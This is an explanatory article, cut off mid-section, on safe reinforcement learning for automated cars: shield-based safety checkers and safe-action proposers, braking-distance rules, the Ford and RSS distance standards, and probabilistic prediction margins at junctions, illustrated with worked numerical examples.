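# Safe reinforcement learning for driving with a safety-checking model and a safe-action proposal model

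## How a car learns by trial and error, and what the two safety models do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. The program, called the learner or agent, starts without instructions for the task. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play Go, control robots and time traffic lights. It suits driving because driving involves many small decisions whose effects add up, and because writing a rule by hand for every traffic situation is very hard.

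Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks in which some mistakes are unacceptable, possibly even during training. One method is shielding, in which a separate component, the shield, blocks the learner's unsafe actions before they reach the controls. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea from earlier work on software controllers to a program that is still learning. Researchers first tried shields in computer games and only recently in robots and cars, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025). The tools are still developing. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits the whole procedure into an ordinary Python training script, and the paper demonstrates it in grid worlds with lava and a pursuing adversary.

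### One lane and a car in front

In the master's thesis *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles*, written at Delft University of Technology, Zoon (2021) trained a simulated Tesla Model 3 to drive in single-lane traffic in CARLA, an open-source simulator for developing and testing automated cars. The car cannot steer and has to drive as fast as possible without hitting the vehicle ahead. On average, it shares the road with about ten other vehicles, driven by the simulator's autopilot. Traffic ranges from an empty road, where full throttle is best throughout, to a jam, where it is best to stand still.

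The *state* is the information the learner has when it decides. Here it is the car's speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead, and that vehicle's speed, all taken directly from the simulator without sensor error. The *action* is one of eleven pedal settings, from −1.0 (full brake) through 0.0 (no pedal) to 1.0 (full throttle) in steps of 0.2. The learner picks one every 1.5 seconds. After each choice it receives a *reward*, which is the car's new speed divided by its maximum speed, or −1 if the car has hit something. An *episode* is one attempt at the road. It lasts at most 30 seconds, or twenty decisions, and ends early if the car collides with something or reaches the end of the road.

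With an illustrative maximum speed of 25 m/s, a car that holds a steady 10 m/s earns 0.4 per decision and 8 over a full episode. A car that drives at 20 m/s earns 0.8 four times, crashes on the fifth decision, and finishes with 2.2. The −1 penalty for crashing equals the reward from only two and a half decisions at 10 m/s. Most of the loss comes from missing the remaining fifteen decisions.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The learner tries to find the policy with the highest *return*, which is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. Each further step into the future multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, so with γ = 0.95, a reward ten decisions away (15 seconds of driving) counts about 0.6 times as much as one now. This setup is called a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present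 state and action. The learner does not know at first how states follow from actions, and finds out by driving.

### From experience to a policy

Zoon used a form of Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is in each state. The estimate, or *Q-value*, is the discounted return the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Once the Q-values are right the policy follows at once: take the action with the highest one. They start out arbitrary, and experience corrects them through the Bellman update:

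Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the max term is the value of the best action available there. The learning rate α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. If the episode has ended, the target is r alone because there are no future rewards.

Suppose the car is doing 10 m/s, 15 m behind a vehicle doing 6 m/s, and the current estimate for full throttle is 2.0. The learner tries full throttle. After 1.5 seconds it is doing 14 m/s and has covered 18 m, while the vehicle ahead has moved 9 m, so the gap is down to 6 m. The reward is 14/25 = 0.56. If the (still poor) estimate for the best action in the new state is 3.0, and γ is 0.95, the target is 0.56 + 2.85 = 3.41. With α = 0.1, the value of full throttle rises from 2.0 to 2.14, which reinforces tailgating. Now suppose the car starts in the same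 state, but the vehicle ahead brakes hard and stops after about 2 m during the 1.5 seconds. The learner could not have distinguished the two cases beforehand from the three state numbers. It hits the vehicle, the target is −1, and the value of full throttle drops from 2.0 to 1.7.

A learner that always took the action it rated highest would never find out about the others. The usual solution is the ε-greedy rule (ε is the Greek letter epsilon), in which the learner takes a random action with probability ε and its highest-rated action otherwise. The random choices are called *exploration* and the others *exploitation*. Zoon started ε at 1 and lowered it linearly to 0 over the first 65% of training. Over 1,000 episodes, nearly every action is random at the start, half are around episode 325, and none are after episode 650. If all episodes lasted equally long, about a third of all decisions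 in training would be random.

Speeds and gaps vary continuously, so a table with one row per state can't list them all. Zoon instead used a *double deep Q-network*, a neural network that takes in the three state numbers and puts out eleven Q-values, one for each pedal setting. Training adjusts the network to bring its outputs closer to the targets in the update rule. The training data come from a *replay memory*, which stores up to 50,000 past experiences, each recording the state, the action, the reward, the next state and whether the episode ended there. Training begins once the memory holds 200 experiences and uses small random batches, which keeps the network from fitting itself to its first few experiences. The targets depend on the network's own Q-values, and training becomes unstable if they shift with every adjustment. A second copy, the target network, therefore supplies the value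 of the next state and changes only once every ten episodes. The method is called "double" because it corrects for overestimated Q-values by using the current network to pick the best next action and the target network to supply that action's value.

### What a crash teaches, and when

A random pedal setting is harmless in much ordinary traffic but dangerous in states where few actions are safe. If only full braking will prevent a collision, a random choice among eleven pedal settings will be wrong ten times in eleven. The ε-greedy rule treats such a state the same as an empty road. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes most exploration methods as "blind to the risk of actions" and adds that random exploration also wastes a good deal of time on irrelevant states. Zoon estimates that an unshielded learner on a real road would travel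 a few hundred metres at best before a collision.

The task already includes a penalty of −1 for crashing, but the car can learn from it only after it has crashed, because until then the replay memory contains no example of the penalty. A larger penalty, such as −1,000, would not help the car avoid its first collision.

One crash may not be enough to teach the car to avoid an action. In the example above, the crash lowered the value of full throttle from 2.0 to 1.7. If the next-best action has a value of 0.5, full throttle still ranks highest, and under the simple update rule it takes seven crashes in that state to bring its value below 0.5. The replay memory reduces the number of crashes needed because the network can train on one recorded crash many times, and a neural network also applies what it learns in one state to similar states. Neither helps the car avoid its first crash, or a kind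 of crash it has not had yet. As a precaution, Zoon saved the network after 800, 900 and 1,000 episodes and kept the best version, because a few batches in a row without collisions might make the network lose what it had learned about avoiding them.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) explain in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that methods that build safety into the reward let the learner try every action, so they can be unsafe during training, especially at the beginning. These methods usually produce a safer policy eventually, but without a formal guarantee, and the trained policy may still fail in states unlike those it trained on. A hand-written reward can also omit something important, and the learner will then exploit the omission.

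Training only in a simulator would avoid real damage, but Zoon is not satisfied with it because behaviour learned in a simulator may not carry over to the road. A car that could learn on the road without crashing would not face that problem, so safety is worth seeking during training as well as after it.

### Changing the objective or changing the exploration

García and Fernández sort the remedies into two groups. The first changes the objective, which is the quantity the learner tries to maximise. The second keeps the objective but changes which actions the learner tries while it learns.

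A simple way to change the objective is to rank policies by their worst return instead of their average. García and Fernández give an example in which two policies have average returns of 311 and 310 (leaving out a term common to both) and worst returns of 44 and 310. A learner that maximises the average return picks the first policy, while one that maximises the worst return picks the second, whose average is only one point lower. Other methods weigh the return against a measure of risk, such as the return's variance or the probability of reaching an error state.

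A third kind sets a limit on some cost. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as

maximise J(π) subject to c(π) ≤ b

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π, c(π) its expected cost and b the bound. For the car, the cost could be the expected number of collisions per episode. The limit then applies to an average, and the learner has to drive, and sometimes crash, to find out what its average is. Setting b to zero sounds like the answer, but Gu and colleagues warn that overly strict bounds can ruin performance. These methods do have a real advantage, which Krasowski and colleagues point out: they need no model of the car or the road, because the learner picks up the safety side from experience. That makes them attractive wherever an unsafe action does no great damage. A collision at 15 m/s falls outside that category.

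Exploration can change in two ways. Risk-directed exploration makes risky actions less likely but does not rule them out. The other way is to use outside knowledge, which can take the form of initial knowledge given before training, a set of demonstrations, or advice from a teacher during training. The teacher may be a person or a simple controller, and García and Fernández stress that it need not be an expert at the task.

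Shields belong with the methods in which a teacher guides exploration. The 2015 survey by García and Fernández came out before anyone had combined shields with reinforcement learning, but Alshiekh and colleagues describe a shield as a teacher that provides safe actions only when absolutely necessary. García and Fernández admit that their two groups overlap somewhat, since a learner with a different objective will also explore differently. A plain shield belongs in the exploration group because it leaves the objective unchanged. The car's reward is still its speed divided by its maximum speed, and the shield only limits which actions it may try.

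### The checker and the proposer

A teacher has to know something the learner does not. Zoon assumes that one of two models is available. In the notation of Krasowski and colleagues they are:

φ(s, a) = 1 if the model verifies action a as safe in state s, and 0 otherwise

ψ(s) = a safe action in state s, for every state in which one exists

The safety-checking model, or *checker*, is a function φ (phi) that takes a situation and an action and returns whether the action is safe. The safe-action proposal model, or *proposer*, is a function ψ (psi) that takes only a situation and returns an action.

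Krasowski and colleagues count an action as safe only if every state it could lead to is safe and also leaves at least one safe action to take next, and so on to the end of the episode. Avoiding a collision for the next 1.5 seconds is not enough. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge, when nothing has gone wrong yet. By induction, a car that starts with a safe action available and takes only safe actions will never run out of them.

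The induction needs a safe starting state. Zoon starts the car on the road at 7 m/s with nothing that it could hit within two time steps, which is long enough to stop. No safe action exists for a car travelling at 20 m/s only 3 m behind a parked lorry, so the definition of ψ sets no requirement in such a state.

Telling safe actions from unsafe ones takes less knowledge than driving well, so a car with a good safety model still has to learn to drive. Könighofer and colleagues explain that a shield can ignore everything that has no bearing on safety, such as a delivery drone's destination, and that the resulting smaller model can be enough to compute a shield even where computing the best policy is out of reach. A rough model also works if its errors are on the cautious side. A proposal model that always brakes fully can be written in one line and prevents most collisions with a vehicle ahead,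 but it can't get the car to its destination. The learner has to find out how to drive fast using the actions the safety model allows.

The assumption is plausible for driving. Zoon points to existing software that judges whether a control action is safe, and to existing formulas that propose safe but not especially efficient actions. Adapting either kind to the task still took manual design work.

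A shield can work with a checker and no proposer. The learner ranks its eleven actions by Q-value, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked action that passes the check. If the top four actions are 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and −0.2, in that order, and the checker returns 0 for only the first three, the car brakes gently at −0.2. An *overruled action* is one the learner chose but the shield blocked, in this case 1.0. At least one action on the list will pass as long as earlier actions were safe and the checker can recognise at least one safe action in each state that follows.

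A proposer can also keep the learner safe without a checker, though less directly. It returns one safe action and doesn't indicate whether the other ten are safe. A shield could carry out the proposed action, ψ(s), every time, which is safe, but then the learner would never get to try anything else. Zoon lets the learner's action differ from the proposed one by an amount that depends on the danger. This amount is zero when the gap to the vehicle ahead is critical, and it covers the whole range of actions when that vehicle is far away. The proposer therefore removes the need to judge every action separately, but someone still has to supply a measure of the danger.

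The simplest way to use both models is to carry out the learner's action if φ returns 1 and the proposed safe action ψ(s) if φ returns 0. This is a form of replacement, one of three standard ways to connect a shield to a learner. The other two are masking, which removes unsafe actions before the learner chooses, and projection, which changes an unsafe action to the nearest safe one.

### Two properties of a good shield

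Alshiekh and colleagues require a shield to have two properties. *Correctness* means that the shield lets no unsafe action through. *Minimum interference* means that it forbids an action only if that action could endanger safety. For the checker, correctness requires that φ(s, a) = 1 only for safe actions, and minimum interference requires that φ(s, a) = 1 for every safe action.

A checker can easily have one of these properties without the other. If it returns 1 for every action, it never interferes, and the car crashes as if it had no shield. If it approves only full braking, it never approves an unsafe action in states where full braking is safe, but the car can't make progress. Having both properties is hard because the checker has incomplete information about what the vehicle ahead will do. When that information isn't enough to determine whether an action is safe, the checker has to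 risk either approving an unsafe action or blocking a safe one.

Krasowski and colleagues require the actions a checker verifies as safe to be a subset of the actions that are safe, so the checker may reject a safe action but may never approve an unsafe one. Correctness is therefore a strict requirement, while minimum interference is a matter of degree. Refusing safe actions is called *over-caution*. This order of priority is sensible because approving an unsafe action can cause a collision, while refusing a safe one makes the car slower. But over-caution can also limit learning, because if the checker wrongly refuses the best action in some state, the learner can train for years without ever trying it.

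Correctness also has a limit, however cautious the definitions are. Könighofer and colleagues point out that the guarantee is always relative to the shield's model of the world. If that model leaves out something that matters for safety, the shield won't stop the car from driving into it.

### Zero collisions from the first episode

Zoon turns all this into an optimisation problem. Write π_k for the policy the car follows in training episode k, and π_K for the final one. Let col(π) be the number of collisions per kilometre under a policy and sp(π) the average speed in metres per second. The aim is to

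maximise sp(π_K) subject to col(π_k) = 0 for every k from 1 to K

The objective includes speed because the car could otherwise avoid collisions by staying parked. Speed matters only for the finished policy, so the car can drive slowly in early episodes without penalty. The ban on collisions covers every episode, including the first ones, when the learner chooses almost every action at random. Ordinary Q-learning can meet that condition only by luck.

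Zoon uses a narrow measure of safety, counting only collisions. It leaves out others, such as keeping to the speed limit, braking gently and slowing down before sharp corners, arguing that they all serve to avoid collisions. A policy that alternates between throttle and brake every 1.5 seconds therefore counts as safe if it hits nothing. Zoon accepts either a proof that a policy can never collide or extensive simulation without a collision as evidence of safety, although a proof is much stronger evidence.

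Each training run on the traffic task covers K = 1,000 episodes, or at most 20,000 decisions and a little over eight hours of driving. CARLA simulates driving in real time, so training takes about as long as it would on a road. Zoon trained five learners for each setting to see how much results varied between runs, then ran each trained policy for another 100 episodes. The baseline was the same double deep Q-network with the same reward but no shield.

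## Writing a safety check from speed and braking distance

A checker that looks only for a collision in the next step can approve an action that makes a later collision unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s is 35 m behind a parked lorry and can brake at 8 m/s². If it coasts for 1.5 seconds, it covers 30 m without hitting anything. It then has 5 m left but needs 25 m to stop, so even with full braking it hits the lorry at about 18 m/s. If it had braked fully at the start, it would have stopped 10 m short of the lorry.

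A car with speed v and deceleration b takes v/b seconds to stop and averages half its initial speed on the way, so it covers v²/2b, which gives the 25 m. Doubling the speed quadruples the distance. A useful checker compares this distance with the gap the car will have after the action.

### Why safety can last for a whole episode

Krasowski and colleagues use a definition of safety under which an approved action leads only to collision-free states that also have an approved action. Their Proposition 1 extends this guarantee to the whole episode if the car starts in a state with an approved action.

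The proof is by induction. The starting state s₀ has an approved action by assumption. The car takes it and arrives in state s₁. Since the checker approved the action, s₁ is free of collisions and has an approved action too. The same reasoning applies at every later step, except that the last state needs no approved action because no decision follows it. The proof works whichever approved action the car takes, so a learner can pick among them at random, as it does early in training.

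Checking every action at every later step would take far too long. Krasowski and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this. One is to compute a *control invariant set* in advance, which is a set of states the car can always stay inside if it acts correctly. The checker then only has to test whether the next state is in the set. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) computes such sets from data, with a probabilistic guarantee, and uses them to filter a learner's actions. The other way is to test whether the action, followed by a fixed sequence of further actions, leads to a safe state. For a car behind another vehicle, the obvious sequence is full braking to a standstill.

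The proof assumes that the car starts in a safe state, that the model, however simple, covers everything the real car and traffic might do, and that the car has complete information about the road. The car must also know its own state to within a known error. If its sensors miss the vehicle ahead, the checker receives the distance to a vehicle further on and may approve full throttle.

### Zoon's two-part checker

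Zoon uses the braking sequence and splits the check into two parts. The first predicts the car's speed and gap at the end of the time step. If v is the present speed, d the gap, a the acceleration that the pedal setting produces and T the length of the step, the predictions are

v′ = v + aT

d′ = d − T · (v + aT/2)

The second equation subtracts the distance the car will drive but adds nothing for the vehicle ahead, as if that vehicle stopped instantly at the start of the step. This worst-case assumption meets Zoon's requirement that every predicted quantity be either exact or more dangerous than the real one, because no real vehicle can stop sooner.

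The second part tests whether the car could still stop after the step. It approves the action if

v′²/2b + 10 < d′

where b is the car's full braking deceleration. The extra 10 m is a buffer that allows for the lengths of the vehicles and keeps a normal distance between them.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s with a gap of 40 m, a time step of 1.5 s, a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s² and braking of 8 m/s². At full throttle, it would cover 18.4 m in one step and reach 14.5 m/s, with 21.6 m of the gap left. It would then need 13.1 m to stop, or 23.1 m with the 10 m buffer, so the checker rejects the action. If the car coasts (treated here as holding its speed), it covers 15 m and has 25 m left. It then needs 6.25 m to stop, or 16.25 m with the buffer, so the checker approves. The highest acceleration the checker would approve is about 2.6 m/s². If acceleration rose evenly with the pedal,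 the learner could use the 0.8 setting but not 1.0.

The induction holds for this checker because it sets aside the distance needed for full braking before it passes an action. With the same numbers, the car has 8.75 m more than it needs after coasting. If it then brakes fully, it stops after 6.25 m with 18.75 m left, which is still 8.75 m more than the buffer. Whenever one action passes, full braking will therefore pass at the next step. Unless the vehicle ahead reverses, its movement can only add to the margin. Zoon's pseudocode has no instruction for a state in which all eleven pedal settings fail, so the car depends on never entering one.

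The checker needs the acceleration that each pedal setting produces, which in CARLA changes with speed. An intern at TNO, the Dutch research institute where Zoon did the project, had measured it for the simulated Tesla more than a thousand times per setting. Zoon uses the higher of the two accelerations measured nearest to the current speed, which again puts any error on the cautious side.

The car had no collisions in training with this checker, which is good evidence that the checker does what the argument requires. However, the simulator guaranteed that the argument's assumptions held. Zoon assumes that accelerations are known exactly and that nothing irregular happens, such as a tree falling onto the road, a child running out or a car driving on the wrong side.

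The checker ignores how far the vehicle ahead would roll while braking, which makes it more over-cautious as speed increases. Zoon considered estimating this distance, but decided that a few metres would make little difference in slow traffic. The vehicle would roll about 2 m at 6 m/s, but 39 m at 25 m/s. Two cars doing 25 m/s on a motorway would need to be 87 m apart, or three and a half seconds of driving, before the checker let the second one even hold its speed.

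### A rule based on closing speed

Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev (2019), in *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by using the difference in speed between the two vehicles. They developed their system at Ford for a simulated three-lane highway. Once a second, the learner chooses whether to accelerate at 2 m/s², hold its speed, brake at 2 m/s² or brake hard at 4 m/s², and whether to change lanes. The check on the vehicle ahead is

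gap − 3 s × closing speed > 15 m

where the closing speed is how much faster the car is than the vehicle ahead. If the condition fails and the car is the faster of the two, a fallback rule picks the action from the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed:

- up to 2 s: brake hard
- more than 2 s and up to 3 s: brake
- more than 3 s: hold the present speed

The car at 10 m/s with a 40 m gap passes the check easily if the vehicle ahead is travelling at 6 m/s, since 40 − 12 = 28 m. If that vehicle is stationary, the result is 10 m and the check fails. The time to collision is still 4 s, so the fallback only stops the car from accelerating. For a lane change, the system applies the same condition to the vehicle ahead and to the front and rear vehicles in the target lane, and abandons the manoeuvre if the condition fails. Zoon's checker has no lane-change check because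 its car can't steer.

The check's weakness is that closing speed alone doesn't determine how much room a car needs. Suppose two cars are doing 30 m/s, 16 m apart. The closing speed is zero, so the check passes. The front car then brakes at 4 m/s². One second later the gap is 14 m and the closing speed is 4 m/s, so the check fails, but the time to collision is 3.5 s and the fallback only holds the rear car's speed. After another second the gap is 8 m and the closing speed is 8 m/s. The rear car now brakes hard, but only as hard as the front car, so the closing speed stays at 8 m/s and they collide a second later.

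A stationary queue causes a different failure. At 30 m/s the check first fails 105 m from the queue, but a car braking at 4 m/s² needs 112.5 m to stop. The rule can therefore approve an action that leaves no safe action afterwards, which violates a condition of the inductive argument. Nageshrao and colleagues also penalise the learner for following less than 1.3 seconds behind another vehicle. This should keep it out of many such situations, but only after it has learned to avoid the penalty.

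A follow-up study with co-authors from Ford, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving* (Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues, 2019), supports these doubts. It tested the same hand-written rule with and without a learned prediction of the traffic. In 3,000 test runs after training, the policy with only the hand-written rule still had collisions, and had more of them when there were more vehicles. Baheri and colleagues argue that such rules can't cover the variety of other drivers' behaviour and may also restrict the car more than necessary. They therefore train a neural network to predict the traffic several steps ahead, and penalise the learner if a predicted state breaks the gap rule. This significantly reduced collisions, but the network only changes the reward and doesn't block any action.

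### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Zoon's checker does not use the speed of the vehicle ahead, and the Ford rule uses only the difference between the two speeds. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a published standard for safe distance, uses both speeds separately. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS expresses five common-sense rules mathematically, starting with "Do not hit someone from behind." The others concern reckless cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and avoiding an accident when possible without causing another.

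For two cars in one lane, the smallest safe gap is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b_r − v_f²/2b_f

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car's speed is v_r and the front car's is v_f. The response time ρ (rho) is how long the rear car takes to start braking, and a is the most it might accelerate in the meantime. After that, it brakes at b_r or harder. The front car brakes at b_f at most. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

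If the gap falls below d_min, the situation is dangerous and the rear car must make a *proper response*. During the response time, it may accelerate at no more than a. It must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A checker based on this rule works as follows. While the gap is safe, it allows any acceleration up to a. In a dangerous situation, once the response time is over, it allows only braking at b_r or harder. The proper response also provides a safe action, so RSS includes a simple proposer.

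The safety proof is an induction over stretches of time instead of single decisions. While the gap is safe, the cars can't collide. When the gap becomes unsafe, the proper response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped, and the argument then starts over. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, to confirm the result for motion along the lane, and translates the proved model into Python code for use in simulation.

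Zoon's check on full throttle is a special case of the RSS formula, with ρ equal to the 1.5 s time step and b_f infinitely large. For a car at 10 m/s, the formula then gives 31.5 m, and Zoon's buffer raises this to 41.5 m, so a gap of 40 m was just too short. An infinite b_f treats every car ahead as if it were standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say "does not allow a normal flow of traffic". They want regulators to set reasonable values instead.

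The table gives the smallest gap at which each rule allows full throttle. The Zoon and RSS columns assume that the learner's car accelerates at 3 m/s², brakes at 8 m/s² and takes 1.5 s to react. In the RSS column, the front car also brakes at up to 8 m/s². The Ford column uses the published thresholds.

| Car's speed | Speed of vehicle ahead | Zoon | Ford rule (Nageshrao and colleagues) | RSS (Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues) |
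|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m/s | 41.5 m | none | 25.3 m |
| 10 m/s | 0 | 41.5 m | 45 m | 31.5 m |
| 25 m/s | 25 m/s | 105.3 m | none | 56.2 m |
| 25 m/s | 0 | 105.3 m | 90 m | 95.3 m |

The Ford rule has no minimum at equal speeds because its fallback applies only when the car is faster than the vehicle ahead. The RSS distances fall quickly as the response time gets shorter. *eRSS-RAMP* (Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2024) cites an average response time of 0.83 s for automated cars in Californian road trials, which would reduce 56.2 m to about 30 m.

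Researchers have combined RSS with reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues report that He and others used it to mask unsafe actions during training and testing, and that Hu and others combined it with learned lane changes. They also mention an open-source RSS library that its developers connected to CARLA, the simulator Zoon used. Nageshrao and colleagues describe their own rules as similar to RSS, but the similarity is loose because their condition has no term for either car's braking distance.

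The RSS distance formula compares only the points where the two cars come to rest, and Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, show that this can miss a collision that happens before the cars stop. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s when the front one brakes at 4 m/s². The rear one holds its speed for a response time of 1 s, then brakes at 8 m/s². The front car stops after 50 m and the rear one after 45 m, so the formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the rear car gains 2 m on the front car before it starts braking and another 2 m before their speeds match, so they collide if the gap is 3 m. The original proof rules this case out by assuming that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. Koopman and colleagues add a second formula for this case and use the larger of the two distances.

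They also calculate how much the safe gap depends on the brakes and the road. For two cars at 25 m/s with a response time of 0.5 s, it ranges from 1.4 m, when the rear car has excellent grip and the front car very little, to 727 m, when the rear car is on ice and the front car is not. Using the worst-case gap on all roads would make the car useless on a dry day. They propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow sets, each with its own limits, and proving the rule safe within each set. The car then has to recognise which set applies, and the proof doesn't cover that step.

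### A rule about blame is not a promise of no collisions

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action *absolutely safe* if no accident can follow it, a standard they point out no car in traffic can meet. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with vehicles on every side, can't prevent one of them from swerving into it. They write that forbidding such situations would mean "staying in the parking lot". Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) therefore aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident and allows for reasonable mistakes by others. If all road users followed the rules and stayed within the assumed limits, there would be no accidents. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) treats that as unrealistic and uses RSS to sort a simulated car's actions into proper and improper ones.

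Driving research often accepts this weaker kind of guarantee. Krasowski and colleagues call it *legal* or *passive* safety, and note that it does not count unavoidable violations caused by others as unsafe. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) defends it by arguing that avoiding every situation in which others could hit the car is neither possible nor sensible. This is a convincing standard for what to demand of a driver, but it is less helpful for estimating how many crashes a learning car will have.

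In *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020) tested a safeguard that braked hard whenever the gap fell below the RSS distance. The car used a conventional car-following program on a simulated three-lane highway with deliberately aggressive drivers. It had 61 collisions in 15,000 runs of up to 30 seconds, covering about 7,200 km. Vehicles in the next lane could cut in suddenly and then brake, leaving the car too close through no fault of its own. Adjusted to ordinary traffic, the rate was about 8 collisions per million kilometres. The safeguard also made the car brake hard 666 times, and Cao and colleagues consider many such interventions unnecessary.

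The experiment tested only RSS's distance rule, with braking limited to 4 m/s². A fuller version would also regulate the car's own lane changes, but it still couldn't stop another driver from cutting in. Both RSS and Zoon's checker can also approve hard braking that gets the car hit from behind, because RSS makes the rear driver responsible for keeping a distance and Zoon's checker ignores following traffic.

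Such a simple checker can work on Zoon's single lane largely because no car can cut in. Zoon's measure of safety also counts every collision, whoever caused it, so on a road with several lanes, a car could follow RSS perfectly in every training episode and still not meet the condition of zero collisions.

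## Checking safety when other road users are unpredictable

Zoon's checker could rely on the vehicle ahead not reversing and on nothing getting between it and the car. At a junction or on a road with several lanes, other road users may turn, cross or cut in. The worst case also becomes harder to define. It's full braking for a vehicle directly ahead, but for one crossing the car's path it may be braking, speeding up or something in between, depending on where the car will be at the time.

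Each extra vehicle also multiplies the number of possible futures. If three vehicles each have four possible actions, there are 64 combinations at every time step and about 10³⁶ possible sequences over twenty steps. Researchers have tested three shortcuts on driving tasks: predicting the most likely movement and adding a margin for error, computing every position that others could legally reach, and calculating the probability that the car will get through safely.

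The same example applies to all three. The learner's car is waiting at a junction and has to drive 7 m to clear the path of a vehicle coming from the side. That vehicle is 40 m from the crossing point and travelling at 10 m/s, so it will arrive in 4 s if its speed stays constant.

### Predicting movements with a margin for error

Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, used prediction to teach a car to turn at a junction without signs. They worked at the Honda Research Institute. Their learner either waits or sets off at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m/s². The check has four steps:

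1. Estimate the speed of every other vehicle and assume that it stays constant.
2. Draw a region around each predicted position. It allows 2 m for detection error and grows with the square of the time ahead.
3. Predict the car's own position for each of the three accelerations, with smaller margins because its intentions are known.
4. Compare the regions at every time step until the car has finished the turn. If any of them overlap, mask that acceleration.

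Isele and colleagues fitted the growth of the margin to recorded errors in constant-speed predictions, aiming to cover six standard deviations. Suppose the margin grows as 0.5 m times the square of the time in seconds. The other vehicle's region then reaches the crossing point after 3.3 s and leaves it after 6 s. The car clears the path in 3.1 s at 1.5 m/s², in 3.7 s at 1.0 m/s² and in 5.3 s at 0.5 m/s². Ignoring the car's own margin, the check allows only the strongest acceleration, because with the other two the car would still be in the path when the region reaches it.

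This check takes little computation because each vehicle has only one predicted path. Each acceleration requires one comparison per vehicle per time step, so three vehicles over twenty steps require sixty comparisons. However, the prediction leaves out most of the ways drivers react to each other.

In the experiment, the car had 20 seconds to turn, counted from the moment the check first found a safe action. Isele and colleagues trained each network on 20,000 simulated trials. One network received a reward for crossing and a penalty for every time step in which another vehicle had to brake. Another received a reward that rose with the car's smallest distance from other vehicles. There were no collisions in training. The second network learned to keep the car farther from other vehicles, and after about 7,000 trials the cluster of crossings with less than 10 m to spare had disappeared. It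 also ran out of time more often than at the start. A higher penalty for running out of time changes how often this happens, but a very high one disturbs the learning.

A hand-written rule with a larger fixed margin performed much worse than the trained networks, so the learner had gained something the safety check alone could not provide. In light traffic, it often let a vehicle pass even though the check allowed the learner to go, while in heavy traffic it tended to take the first opening.

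The collision record is encouraging, but the simulated drivers followed a standard car-following model and braked for the car when necessary. Isele and colleagues also tried the distance-keeping network on a real automated car turning left at an unsigned T-junction in Mountain View, California, but they give no figures for that trial.

### How much the margin guarantees

The guarantee is based on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any probability distribution with a finite variance. The chance that a value is k or more standard deviations from the mean is at most 1/k². Only errors in one direction are dangerous, because a vehicle that is further away than predicted can't hit the car. Isele and colleagues therefore halve the bound to 1/(2k²), which gives 5.6% for a margin of three standard deviations.

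Halving is valid only if errors in both directions are equally likely. Without that symmetry, the best general bound for one side is 1/(1 + k²) at k standard deviations, or 10% at three. Errors at a junction are unlikely to be symmetrical, since most cars can brake much harder than they can accelerate.

The calculation also depends on how other drivers respond. Isele and colleagues split the measured variation into deliberate control and random noise. In their example, the standard deviations are 5 m in total, 4 m for control and 3 m for noise (5² = 4² + 3²). A margin of three total standard deviations is 15 m. If the other driver moves away from the car by two control deviations, or 8 m, noise would have to carry the vehicle 23 m back toward the car to take it outside the margin. That distance is 7.7 noise deviations, so the bound falls to 0.85%.

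If the driver instead moves 8 m towards the car, noise has to account for only 7 m, or 2.3 standard deviations, and the bound rises to 9.2%, almost eleven times as high. Isele and colleagues calculate only the favourable case because they assume that drivers want to avoid a crash. The unfavourable case applies to a driver who hasn't noticed the car or who speeds up to close the gap.

For m vehicles, the bounds add up to m/(2κ²), where κ (kappa) is the margin in standard deviations of the noise. To get below one in 10,000 for a single vehicle, κ has to exceed 70. In this example, that means a margin of more than 210 m, which no car could use at a junction. Large prediction errors are probably much rarer in practice than Chebyshev's inequality allows for, so the method may well be safer than its bound, but the evidence for that comes from the simulation.

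### Computing every position others could reach

A group at the Technical University of Munich replaces the likely path with the set of all positions a vehicle could occupy at each future moment, called a *reachable set*. Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, build this set from three simpler ones:

- every position the vehicle could reach with a given maximum acceleration in any direction
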